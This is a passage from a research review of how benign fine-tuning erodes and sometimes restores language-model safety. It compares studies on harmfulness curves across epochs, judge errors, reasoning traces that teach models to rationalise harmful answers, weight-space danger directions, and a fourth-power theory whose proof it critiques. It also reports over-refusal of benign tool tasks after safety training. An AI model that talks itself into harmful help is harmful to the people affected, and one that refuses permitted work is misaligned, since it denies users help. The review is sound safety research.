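Vishnubhotla and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for recovery. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) on five benign datasets for five epochs. They trained each combination of model and dataset with four LoRA settings (rank 16 or 64, with a smaller or larger set of trained layers), for 80 runs in total. After each epoch, they used Llama Guard 3 to judge the model's answers to 1,840 harmful requests.

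Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and fell in the later ones. Both 8B models ended about as harmful as they had started. Qwen3 4B, which started at an unusually high 27%, became safer, and only Llama 3.2 1B ended more harmful on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, harmfulness trended downward over the epochs in all four sets of requests.

An epoch ranged from about 138 steps (on ARC, science questions with one-letter answers) to about 797 (on Alpaca). Harmfulness was first measured after a full epoch, so it may have peaked earlier and higher than the curves show. The learning rate also fell linearly during each run, so the later epochs made smaller updates as well as repeating the data. Smaller updates would normally slow a loss of safety rather than reverse it, but they might let a model settle after a noisy start. Repeating the runs with a constant learning rate would show whether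 the recovery depends on the falling rate.

Harmfulness may also have fallen because the models began to refuse more requests of every kind. One of the benchmarks, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only its 200 unsafe prompts. The smallest model, at least, did not become less harmful by refusing more, since its compliance often rose while its harmfulness fell.

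Deliberate safety training shows why over-refusal is worth measuring. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful tasks that involve tools such as web search and email. They tested each model on 176 harmful tasks and 176 benign counterparts.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before | After | Benign tasks refused, before | After |
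|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0% | 79.5% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% | 88.6% | 0.6% | 12.5% |

The model that refused most harmful tasks also refused most benign ones. Leaving the benign tasks out of Qwen's training data lowered its score on benign tasks from 64.2% to about 35%. Plotting only harmfulness can therefore hide a loss of usefulness, although these comparisons cover only finished models and don't show how over-refusal grows with the number of training steps.

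### Choosing the checkpoint by task accuracy

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model learns its task. They give the example of SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two widely cited methods for protecting safety. The results for these methods are hard to compare because they were tested with different, arbitrarily chosen layers, ranks, learning rates, numbers of epochs, harmful requests and judges. A developer would normally keep the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out examples, so that is the checkpoint whose safety matters.

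In these runs, accuracy was generally highest after the final epoch, so a developer would probably have trained for more than one or two epochs. A study that stopped that early would have measured safety near its worst. The table gives the harmfulness rate, in per cent, of the most accurate checkpoint for each model and task. BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage, and the science set has worked explanations.

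| Model | Before training | GSM8K | Science | BoolQ | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

Apart from the two Qwen results on ARC, the 8B models stayed within three percentage points of where they began. Some of these changes may not be real, because with 1,840 requests, two rates of this size could differ by about one and a half points by chance.

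Choosing checkpoints by accuracy also changes how effective a protective method appears. After ordinary LoRA training, SafeLoRA compares each update with the direction from the unaligned base model's weights to the aligned model's, and projects the update onto that direction if the two are too dissimilar. On the science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama 3.1 8B had a harmfulness rate of 6.7%, against 3.6% for ordinary LoRA, and was also less accurate. The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint had a rate of 3.3%. If safety recovers by itself during ordinary fine-tuning, a protective method will look more useful after one epoch than after five.

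The rule works less well on easy tasks. Models learned ARC and BoolQ quickly, so a negligible difference in accuracy could determine whether the rule picks an early checkpoint or a late one, even if their safety is quite different. The rule also lets the training budget vary between the methods being compared. For a study of budgets, the full curve is more informative than the best checkpoint, as long as accuracy is reported alongside safety at every point.

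### One-letter answers judged unsafe

The large ARC figures for the Qwen models mostly reflect the judge's errors on stray one-letter answers. BoolQ, whose answers average about four tokens, caused a similar problem. One Llama 3.1 8B model trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE" when asked for help destroying evidence of a murder.

Llama Guard probably misclassifies such answers because they look nothing like the conversations it was trained on. If all of Qwen3 4B's answers were harmless stray letters, its false-positive rate would be 48.7%, but some answers may have been coherent, so the real rate is unknown. On both tasks, the Qwen models' harmfulness scores fluctuated far more during training than on the other datasets, so part of any apparent decline or recovery there may reflect a change in how often Llama Guard misclassified answers.

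A different judge could reverse the result. The evaluator from SORRY-Bench, another of the benchmarks, checks whether an answer contains content that directly helps with the request, and a single letter presumably does not. The mistake also affects claims about protective methods. SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint for Qwen3 4B on ARC scored 4.5%, compared with 48.7%, but SafeLoRA also made answers more coherent, which may account for much of the improvement.

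To detect the problem, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the answers, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. For Qwen3 4B, the harmfulness score rose with perplexity. They recommend reporting perplexity alongside any safety score. They also suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the fine-tuning task, such as multiple choice, which would test the model on what it can still do.

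This error cannot explain the whole pattern of rise and recovery, because the pattern also appeared after training on Alpaca, GSM8K and the science questions, which all have full-sentence answers.

### Reasoning improves while safety gets worse

Other abilities can fall and recover in a single training run, while safety does not. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 20,480 maths problems with solutions written by another model, Qwen3 32B. Each solution followed a long reasoning trace in which Qwen3 32B tried approaches, checked them and backtracked. The standard run made eight passes through the data with a batch size of 256, for a total of 640 steps.

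The table shows scores for Qwen3 14B, in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Step | Competition maths | Coding | Graduate science | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

At step 20, the model had lost more than half of its coding score. Its answers to one set of maths problems had also grown from about 1,100 tokens to 22,700, which suggests that it had copied the length of the training traces before it could use them. Instruction following was still below its starting level after one epoch but slightly above it by step 640, so a researcher who stopped after one epoch would have concluded that maths training harms it.

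Safety did not follow this path. Ren and colleagues used 300 harmful requests to test it at checkpoints during the run. GPT-4.1 scored the final answers from 1 to 5 without seeing the reasoning, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The attack success rate for Qwen3 14B rose from 20.0% before training to 53.7% at step 640. It also rose substantially for Qwen3 8B and InternLM2.5 20B.

A second dataset had the same problems and final solutions but no reasoning traces. After training on it, Qwen3 14B had an ASR of 23.3%, within the margin of error of its starting value. Maths content alone therefore did little harm to safety in this experiment.

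The averages over the checkpoints give some idea of the curve's shape. The ASR averaged 44.8% with traces and 24.7% without them. If these averages cover the eight checkpoints used for the other tests (steps 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640), the first seven checkpoints with traces averaged about 43.5%. Had the ASR stayed at 20% through step 80, the next three checkpoints would have had to average about 75%, which is unlikely given that the run ended at 53.7%. Much of the safety loss probably came within the first epoch, and the final ASR was still above the average. This looks more like an early fall in safety with no full recovery than a steady decline, although the ASR may have peaked higher and then fallen modestly.

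#### What the traces may have taught

Ren and colleagues think that long reasoning trains a model to persist through obstacles, including its own reluctance to answer. In their examples, the trained model's responses began with the danger of the request, then justified answering as educational and gave harmful details. They used a list of phrases to detect such self-rationalisation, and found it in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training without traces and 67.3% after training with them. Its frequency correlated almost perfectly with the ASR across the checkpoints of the run with traces (r = 0.98).

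A response counted as self-rationalising if its reasoning contained more than two of the phrases, so longer reasoning had more chances to qualify. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Answers on other tests were longest early in the run, while the final rate of self-rationalisation was well above its average of 47.6%. But when two quantities both rise with training, their correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other. A better test would be to delete the rationalising sentences from the model's reasoning and let it answer again.

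The comparison also held steps and examples equal, but not tokens. A reasoning trace adds up to thousands of tokens to an otherwise identical example, so the run with traces trained on many more tokens. A run without traces, given enough extra examples to match that token count, would separate the effect of the traces' content from the effect of their length.

#### Erosion in a base model

Safety erosion usually means that a model loses safe behaviour it learned in post-training. Ren and colleagues started from base models, which had no deliberate safety training to lose because they had not been post-trained. Qwen3 14B's refusals must have come from pretraining, perhaps from text written by other assistants. Some of its harmless answers may also have been failed attempts to comply with harmful requests, in which case training could raise the ASR just by making the model more competent.

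The run without traces helps check this explanation. It raised the model's instruction-following score from 64.2% to 71.7% and greatly improved the rated quality of its answers to ordinary requests, but the ASR barely moved. Becoming a better assistant was not enough to make this model much more harmful. However, this model's 53.7% doesn't show what the same traces would do to a model with thorough safety training. Such a model might lose more safety because it has more to lose, or less because its refusals are better established.

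### Repeated and fresh data over 640 steps

An extra epoch adds training steps and repeats the data. Ren and colleagues separated the two by training Qwen3 14B on maths problems with reasoning traces in three ways, each for 640 steps.

| Distinct examples | Passes | Batch size | Competition maths | Coding | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
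| 2,560 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 63.4% |
| 20,480 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 59.8% |

The last two runs took the same number of steps and processed the same number of examples, but one trained on 2,560 problems eight times and the other on 20,480 problems once. The run with repeated problems scored clearly higher on reasoning and coding. Its instruction following also returned to about the starting level of 64.2%, while the other run's was still below it.

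Safety scores for these runs could help explain the recovery over five epochs, but Ren and colleagues do not report them. If repetition also restores safety, a single pass over a large dataset would leave a model less safe than several passes over a small one. Testing the three finished models on harmful requests would take little compute, though the ASR might simply be high for all three because the data contains reasoning traces.

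Recovery of general ability also has limits. With 16 epochs and a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, some scores began to fall again late in the run. At twice that rate, most scores did, including maths. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, never properly recovered. Llama 3.2 1B, also a small model, was the only one in the five-epoch experiment that ended less safe on average. Small models may generally be slower to get past the early damage, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two models in different experiments, and one result concerns ability while the other concerns safety.

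### A steady drift towards harm

The clearest case of continued decline is in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained the chat version of Qwen3 8B with LoRA on 5,000 benign Dolly examples for ten epochs. They used a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which gave 6,250 very small steps. The model's safety score fell from about 5 to about 4 early in the run, then dropped quickly to below 1.

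They wanted to know where the weights were going. To find a "danger" direction, they trained a copy of the model on 3,000 harmful examples and took the difference in weights, $V = \theta_{harmful} - \theta_0$. A safety direction came from a copy trained with DPO on safety preferences. At each checkpoint $t$ of the benign run, they measured how far the model had moved along each direction:

$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\; \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert} \right\rangle.$$

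Movement along the danger direction rose steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. Most of the drift came early, when the safety score had fallen by only a point. The score then collapsed even as the drift slowed. Wang and colleagues connect this with the safety basin, in which a model can move somewhat before its safety collapses. Llama 2 7B showed the same two phases, as did Llama 3.1 8B on Dolly. On Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B's safety declined more evenly.

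The danger direction may partly reflect SFT itself rather than danger. Wang and colleagues produced it with SFT, which the benign run also used, but they produced the safety direction with DPO. Any SFT run might move a model some way along a direction that another SFT run produced, whatever the data. Comparing the drift with a third direction, from SFT on safe answers to harmful requests, would show how much of it is related to harm. Wang and colleagues did confirm that pushing the original weights along the danger direction makes the model less safe, so the direction captures danger at least partly.

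#### How large the collapse was

The safety score is the average output of a reward model. The paper describes higher outputs as safer in one place, but elsewhere calls the output a cost, which would make lower outputs safer. Models with lower safety scores had higher attack success rates throughout the main tests, so a higher score means a safer model, and the fall from 5 to below 1 is a real loss of safety.

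The same results allow a rough conversion of scores into ASR. Among the Qwen3 8B models that Wang and colleagues trained on subsets of Dolly, those with scores between 0.5 and 1.2 had ASRs of about 10% to 21%, and those with scores above 3 had ASRs of about 1% to 5%. A collapse to just below 1 may therefore mean that the model answered roughly one harmful request in six, which is serious but less dramatic than the curve suggests. The scale may also partly explain why the first phase looks slow, since scores of 4 and 5 probably both correspond to very few harmful answers.

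Safety fell further in runs with more data. The final score was 3.8 with 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 with 50,000. All runs lasted ten epochs, so the larger dataset also meant about 62,500 steps instead of 3,750. The larger drop could therefore be due to the extra data, the extra steps, or both.

#### Scoring single examples

Wang and colleagues used the two directions to predict which examples do the most harm. For an example $z$, let $\Delta W_m(z)$ be the change that one training step on it would make to weight matrix $m$. Its risk score is

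$$\sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert},\; \hat{V}_{danger,m} - \hat{V}_{safety,m} \right\rangle,$$

where the hats mark directions scaled to length one. Dividing by the size of each update stops very short answers from dominating the ranking, the problem that Guan and colleagues tried to fix by adding a term for length.

One study trained a separate Qwen3 8B on each of five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, taken from different parts of its risk ranking, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. From the riskiest group to the safest, the attack success rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. All five runs took 1,250 steps, so whether a long run destroys safety depends heavily on the training data. The ranking method ordered the groups correctly in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction, whereas earlier gradient methods rarely did.

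That success rate is somewhat inflated. The score depends on the checkpoint used to compute it, and Wang and colleagues sometimes switched checkpoints when their first choice did not predict the damage consistently. A developer would have to choose the checkpoint before seeing the damage.

### Why the curves disagree

The three experiments differ in almost every setting that could affect the curve.

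| | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Instruction-tuned, 1B to 8B | Base, 8B to 20B | Chat, 7B to 8B |
| Peak learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Steps | About 690 to 3,990 | 640 | 6,250 with 5,000 examples |
| Safety measure | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4.1, scores of 5 only | Reward model |
| Safety over the run | Falls, then recovers | Falls with traces, nearly flat without | Keeps falling |

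The model and dataset cannot be the main reason safety recovered in one experiment but kept falling in the other, because both experiments included Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and used the Alpaca dataset.

The amount of training is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues took more steps, but each was much smaller. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives 0.03 for their run on 5,000 examples. The runs of Vishnubhotla and colleagues would reach that total after about 156 steps at their peak rate, well before the end of the first epoch on Alpaca or GSM8K. Even Wang and colleagues' run on 50,000 Alpaca examples comes to only 0.31. That equals about two epochs of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Alpaca runs, roughly where harmfulness stopped rising. The steady decline in safety that Wang and colleagues found might therefore have reversed with more training.

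This product is a crude measure. It put Qi and colleagues' Alpaca runs in the wrong order, and the two experiments scaled their LoRA updates differently. A direct test would be to continue the Dolly run at a higher learning rate and check whether the score recovers.

Whether safety falls also depends on how safe the model was before fine-tuning. Qwen3 4B initially gave harmful answers to 27% of requests, so it had room to improve, whereas a model that starts near 0% can only stay there or get worse. Averaging results from the two kinds of model would produce a flat curve that doesn't match either kind.

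The judges could explain part of the remaining difference. A reward model can detect a gradual change in tone or caution even if no refusal becomes a harmful answer, but a classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" will miss it. Counting only the worst score out of five, as Ren and colleagues did, hides even more of the early change. Wang and colleagues already used Llama Guard 3 to compute ASRs in their other tests, so they could apply it to the saved checkpoints of the long run without more training.

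Each of these measures would miss some kinds of late change. In the experiment on six objectives, persona drift became clear only at the largest budgets, so a model whose harmful answers had returned to their starting level might still have changed in other ways.

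## Why would differences start small and grow?

Two training choices can look equally safe in a short run because training on harmless data may hardly affect a model's safety at first. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed theory of how the damage builds up. According to the theory, a run starts in a direction that barely matters for safety and then curves towards directions that matter more, so the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time. But the proof has a gap, and the experiments do not measure whether the loss grows at that rate. Simpler explanations fit the results on training objectives about as well.

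### Safety loss near the starting point

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability a model gives to ideal responses, such as refusals of harmful requests. Let $S(\theta)$ be the drop in this average when training moves the weights from their starting values $\theta^*$ to $\theta$. Because they assume the starting model already responds ideally, $S$ equals the KL divergence of the starting model from the trained one, averaged over the safety prompts. It is therefore zero at the start and never negative.

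A smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, so its Taylor series there begins with the squared term. If only one weight changes, by an amount $s$, the safety loss is

$$S \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature. Moving the weight by 0.1 costs 0.5 if $\lambda$ is 100 and only 0.00005 if $\lambda$ is 0.01. With many weights, the same approximation is

$$S(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

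$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in which the weights can move, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. If only a few eigenvalues are large, only movement along their eigenvectors reduces safety much.

Benign fine-tuning is often harmful, even though a random change to the weights would almost entirely miss the sensitive directions. If a model with 8 billion weights has 20 such directions, an average random update has only 2.5 billionths of its squared length in them. Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can still do harm because its direction changes during training.

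### How the path bends

Write $g(\theta)$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. In continuous time, gradient descent moves the weights by

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -g(\theta).$$

Here $t$ is training time, which for plain gradient descent is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Differentiating again gives the acceleration. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the chain rule gives

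$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -H\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = Hg.$$

The path near the start is therefore

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 Hg + O(t^3),$$

with $g$ and $H$ taken at $\theta^*$. This is the school formula for motion under constant acceleration. Even if the initial velocity $-g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, the acceleration $Hg$ may have one.

An example with two weights shows how this happens. Both weights start at zero. The weight $x$ helps with the task, and safety depends only on $s$, with $S = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$. Let the fine-tuning loss be

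$$L = -x + kxs.$$

Its gradient is $(-1+ks,\; kx)$, which is $(-1, 0)$ at the start, so training at first increases $x$ and leaves $s$ alone. As $x$ grows, the gradient for $s$ stops being zero. Since $x$ is about $t$,

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -kx \approx -kt, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}kt^2.$$

Putting this into the safety loss gives

$$S \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}kt^2\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda k^2 t^4}{8}.$$

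The fourth power arises because movement into the sensitive direction grows as $t^2$ and the safety loss squares that movement.

### The conditions and the theorems

Springer and colleagues generalise this to many weights. Let $P$ be the projection onto the $d$ most sensitive directions. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
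2. Initial orthogonality: the starting gradient is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions, so $\lVert Pg \rVert \le \varepsilon$.
3. Curvature coupling: the acceleration has a component of at least $\gamma$ in the sensitive directions, so $\lVert F^{1/2}PHg \rVert \ge \gamma$.

The factor $F^{1/2}$ multiplies movement along each direction by the square root of the curvature in that direction, so that squaring the result and halving it gives the safety loss.

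One theorem gives the cost of moving into the sensitive directions:

$$S(\theta) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta-\theta^*)\rVert^2 - O(\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^3).$$

The other gives a minimum for how far training moves into them:

$$\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\rVert \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3).$$

Leaving out the $\varepsilon$ and error terms and substituting the movement into the cost gives

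$$S \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

The paper's corollary instead has a safety loss proportional to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$. The extra $\lambda$ counts the curvature twice, because the paper formally defines $\gamma$ as the weighted acceleration, which already includes it. In the two-weight example, the acceleration is $k$ and the weighted acceleration is $\gamma = k\sqrt{\lambda}$, so $\gamma^2$ already equals $\lambda k^2$. The extra factor would be right for the unweighted $\gamma$ used in the paper's introduction. The proof in the appendix correctly ends without the extra $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were 100, the corollary's safety loss would be a hundred times too large.

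The $\varepsilon$ term delays the point at which the bound becomes informative. The minimum movement is above zero only when $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2 > \varepsilon t$, which means

$$t > \frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this happens at $t = 0.5$. Before then, the model may or may not have lost safety. The appendix also multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the square root of the largest eigenvalue, so this happens later if the most sensitive direction is very sharp.

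If the starting gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions, safety can degrade even if the path doesn't bend. With an overlap of size $c$, movement along those directions grows as $ct$, and the safety loss is at least about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda c^2t^2$. Doubling the training time then multiplies the loss by 4, compared with 16 under the fourth-power law. Direct overlap degrades safety earlier, because $t^2$ is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small.

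### Why a gap can appear without a threshold

The theory applies to any smooth fine-tuning loss, so two objectives could have different values of $\gamma$. Suppose the values are 0.2 and 0.1, and each objective's safety loss is exactly $\gamma^2t^4/8$.

| Training time $t$ | Loss, $\gamma = 0.2$ | Loss, $\gamma = 0.1$ | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 4 |
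| 4 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 4 |

One objective is always four times as damaging as the other, but the gap between them grows as the fourth power of $t$, so it is 256 times as large at $t = 4$ as at $t = 1$. If the measurement error is 0.05, the separation point is at about $t = 1.9$, although nothing special happens inside either model at that time. Measurements ten times as precise would move the separation point only to about $t = 1.07$, so detecting a difference much earlier requires far more precise measurements.

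The same argument works without the fourth power. Two losses that both grow as $t^2$ also keep a constant ratio while the gap between them widens, so late separation is weak evidence for the theory.

The attack success rate (ASR) can make the change look more sudden than it is. If a model always gives its most likely response to a harmful request, its probability of refusing could fall from 99% to 51% and it would still refuse. A small further drop would make it comply, even though $S$ had grown smoothly throughout.

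### A gap in the proof

The error term in the cost theorem is more serious than it looks. It grows with the cube of the distance from the start, and that distance grows in proportion to $t$. For some constant $C$, the combined bound is therefore

$$S \ge \frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8} - Ct^3.$$

When $t$ is small, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the right-hand side is negative. It becomes positive only after $t = 8C/\gamma^2$, by which time the model may have moved too far for the approximations to hold. The corollary's claim of fourth-power growth from the start of training therefore does not follow.

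The two-weight example can be changed to make the claim false. Keep the fine-tuning loss, but let the safety loss be

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(s + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2\right)^2.$$

All three conditions still hold with the same $\gamma$ because the curvature at the starting point has not changed. But the safest weights now lie along a curve, $s = -\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, and the training path bends almost exactly along it. With $\lambda = 1$, $k = 0.2$ and $t = 1$, the fourth-power formula gives a loss of at least 0.005, while the actual loss is about 0.0000005.

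An appendix to the paper partly addresses this problem by allowing the sensitive directions to turn during training. This subtracts a term $\rho t^2$ from the minimum movement. The appendix therefore requires $\gamma$ to be larger than $\rho$, though by the paper's own inequality it would have to be more than $2\rho$. The main text describes the effect of this turning as a minor correction, but it grows as fast as the movement itself. Springer and colleagues' conclusion that degradation is "structurally inevitable" is therefore too strong. The fourth-power law is a reasonable guess for models in which the path bends faster than the safe region does, but whether real models are like that has to be measured.

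The theory also cannot describe a model that becomes safer, because $S$ is never negative. Some models in the five-epoch experiments did become safer, so they cannot have started with ideal responses.

### What the experiments test

Springer and colleagues first checked for low-rank sensitivity. They computed gradients for 100 safe responses, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions and found that a few eigenvalues of $F$ were much larger than the rest. Some concentration was guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. Guo and colleagues made a more useful comparison, using 100 safety examples and 100 science examples. Curvature was concentrated for both, but more so for safety, where the top direction held 49% of the measured curvature, than for science, where it held 27%.

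The main experiment fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the harmfulness of the models' responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
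| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen for damage | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

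Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs on Llama scored 1.10, just below the original model's 1.11.

To predict these scores, they calculated how far each run had moved the weights along the sensitive directions. If $\Delta W$ is the change in a weight matrix, written as one long vector, and $R$ compresses it to 4,096 dimensions, the overlap score is

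$$(R\,\Delta W)^\top F\,(R\,\Delta W).$$

Apart from a factor of two, this is the quadratic estimate of the safety loss. It can be used to test whether movement along the sensitive directions is correlated with harm, but not how that movement arose. Computing it requires the finished model, so a developer could use it before a safety test but not before training.

With all weights trained, bad advice and openly harmful data had much higher overlap scores than the benign datasets. The Alpaca examples chosen for damage made both models very harmful, but their scores did not clearly stand out. This case matters most because the examples' content is harmless, so a developer would not spot the danger by reading them. GSM8K was in the low-overlap group, yet it made Qwen almost as harmful as the bad advice did.

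With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, or that bending matters more when updates have to be low-rank. Vennemeyer and colleagues used LoRA in all their runs, so the theory has the least support in the setting where objectives appeared to separate late.

#### Initial overlap and bending

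Springer and colleagues did not measure the initial overlap or the curvature coupling. They consider second-order analysis too expensive, which is true of the full matrix $H$. But the condition involves only the product $Hg$, which two gradient calculations can approximate. For a small number $h$,

$$Hg \approx \frac{g(\theta^*+h\,g(\theta^*)) - g(\theta^*)}{h}.$$

Rounding errors might be a problem at low numerical precision, but the cost should not be.

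Guo and colleagues provide indirect evidence on the initial overlap. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient of harmful data, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 that matched least. The attack success rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Avoiding the harmful direction at the start reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, as one would expect if the path bends. However, He and colleagues had already found that similarity to harmful data alone poorly predicts which examples do damage, so these 100 examples may still have overlapped with the sensitive directions.

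*RefusalGuard* (2026) recorded a sharp rise in interference between the training updates and the directions involved in refusal when Llama 3.1 8B trained on ten harmful examples. There is therefore little reason to expect a harmless start with harmful data, and quadratic growth is more plausible than fourth-power growth. The same is probably true of the benign examples that broke Llama 2's safety within five steps, because He and colleagues had selected them for their direct gradient overlap. Springer and colleagues nonetheless cite that collapse in support of their theory.

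The theorems assume plain gradient descent, but Qi and colleagues, for example, used AdamW. On its first step, AdamW moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. If the task weight had a gradient of 1 and the sensitive weight had a gradient of 0.01, both would move about equally, so the first step would no longer be nearly perpendicular to the sensitive direction.

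#### The missing time series

Springer and colleagues trained each model for a single budget, so their results can't be used to estimate the exponent. A direct test would measure $S$ at several checkpoints of a run with a constant learning rate. Doubling the number of steps should multiply $S$ by about 16 if the fourth-power law holds and by about 4 if direct overlap dominates. Fitting a curve to ASR is less direct because the theorems don't describe ASR.

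### Are there separate safety directions?

The theory requires that there be a small set of sensitive directions, and that training on an unrelated task avoid them at first. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found none. They subtracted each base model's weights from the aligned model's and ranked the directions in the difference by how far the weights had moved along each one. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update along the top directions.

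Harmful updates and maths updates had about the same share in the top directions. If those directions were specific to safety, the share of harmful updates should have been larger. Updates along the top directions were also more effective than updates along random ones, both at improving maths performance and at making models harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions of general learning, in which any change has a large effect on behaviour.

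They also trained models on maths data with 20% harmful examples mixed in. For Qwen2.5 3B, maths accuracy rose from 61% to 73% and the harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping only the part of the update in the top half of the directions gave 65% and 1.69, which removed most of the increase in harmfulness but also most of the gain in accuracy. The whole updates for maths and harmful data overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update.

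Other results suggest that safety occupies a small subspace. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) estimates that this subspace has fewer than 20 dimensions. After harmful fine-tuning, a correction along 20 directions restored a model's earlier level of safety, reportedly without making it less useful. The dispute is still open, as *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (October 2026) described safety as highly entangled with general learning, while proposing a way to separate the two.

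The two sides may be answering different questions, since a direction can be one of the few that matter for safety and also matter for maths. Springer and colleagues define their directions by curvature, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues used the directions in which alignment training had moved the weights, so the two sets may differ. But if the most sensitive directions for safety are also the most useful for learning maths, maths training will probably overlap with them from the start. Low-rank sensitivity would then hold but initial orthogonality would fail, so the safety loss would grow as $t^2$. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues have a simpler theory of this kind. For a least-squares objective, they prove a lower bound on the side effects of fine-tuning that depends only on overlap.

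#### Can a fixed projection protect safety?

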